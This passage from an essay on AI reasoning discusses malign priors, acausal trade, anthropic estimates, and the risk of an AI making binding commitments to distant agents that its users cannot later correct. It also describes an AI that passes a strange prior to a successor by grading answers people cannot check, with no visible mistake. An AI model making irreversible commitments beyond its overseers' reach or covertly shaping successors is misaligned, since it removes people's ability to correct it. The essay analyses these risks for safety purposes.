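Malign hypotheses also make joint revision difficult, because they may predict correctly until an important decision. Until then, neither the people nor the AI would see an error in the record, so they could find the problem only through argument. Argument sometimes helps. It changed Wyeth's mind about the universal prior, though nine years after Christiano's blog post.

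Letting the AI explore such arguments could be dangerous as well. One commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* noted that logical reasoning can be malign in the same way as a prior, because an AI may use it to work out what hostile agents would do and which arguments they would use. The commenter would let one part of a system study such agents and their arguments but keep its conclusions away from parts they could harm. This is less restrictive than Yudkowsky's advice to keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, but it depends on barriers inside the AI that nobody has built.

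### Decisions that can't wait

Most tasks people give an AI don't require settling these questions. An assistant can summarise a study, for example, without deciding how many copies of itself exist.

A binding commitment to distant agents would require answers to these questions much earlier. In acausal trade, two agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI considering such a trade has to estimate how many potential partners there are and what policies they follow. According to DiGiovanni, evidence won't settle these estimates, partly because the agents have strategic reasons not to let their decisions depend on what they learn about one another. Learning more details could even weaken an agent's position, so the usual policy of waiting for more information isn't obviously safe.

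The AI's theory of anthropic reasoning could determine whether it accepts Matolcsi's offer of ten planets, which is attractive to an AI that thinks its chance of being simulated is above one in eleven. An AI that estimates the chance at 91% would accept, and one that estimates it at 1% would refuse. If the AI made a binding commitment based on either figure, its users couldn't correct the decision after more reflection. DiGiovanni also notes that anthropics affects which of the distant agents' values an AI would try to serve if it cooperated with them.

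Designers could instead forbid the AI to make any such commitment until people have thought about it for longer. They could adopt this rule without agreeing on a prior, and could change it later. They would lose any advantages of committing early, and competition might push some developers to allow such commitments. But this rule seems much easier to justify than a permanent bargain based on a probability like AlignedBot's 0.213.

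Space colonisation could force a choice too, if the first settlers' decisions were hard to undo. Using old AIs to train new ones could also force one. DiGiovanni warns that the first AIs people rely on may pass their attitudes to their successors. If an AI with a strange prior graded its successor's answers to questions that people couldn't check, it could teach the successor the same prior without either making a visible mistake.

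Designers who own the sealed-room predictor would face the issue on the first day. To act on its answer a year before they can check it, they have to trust its prior on exactly the kind of question that simulators would choose. They can put off deciding whether to trust the prior only if they don't ask the predictor the question.
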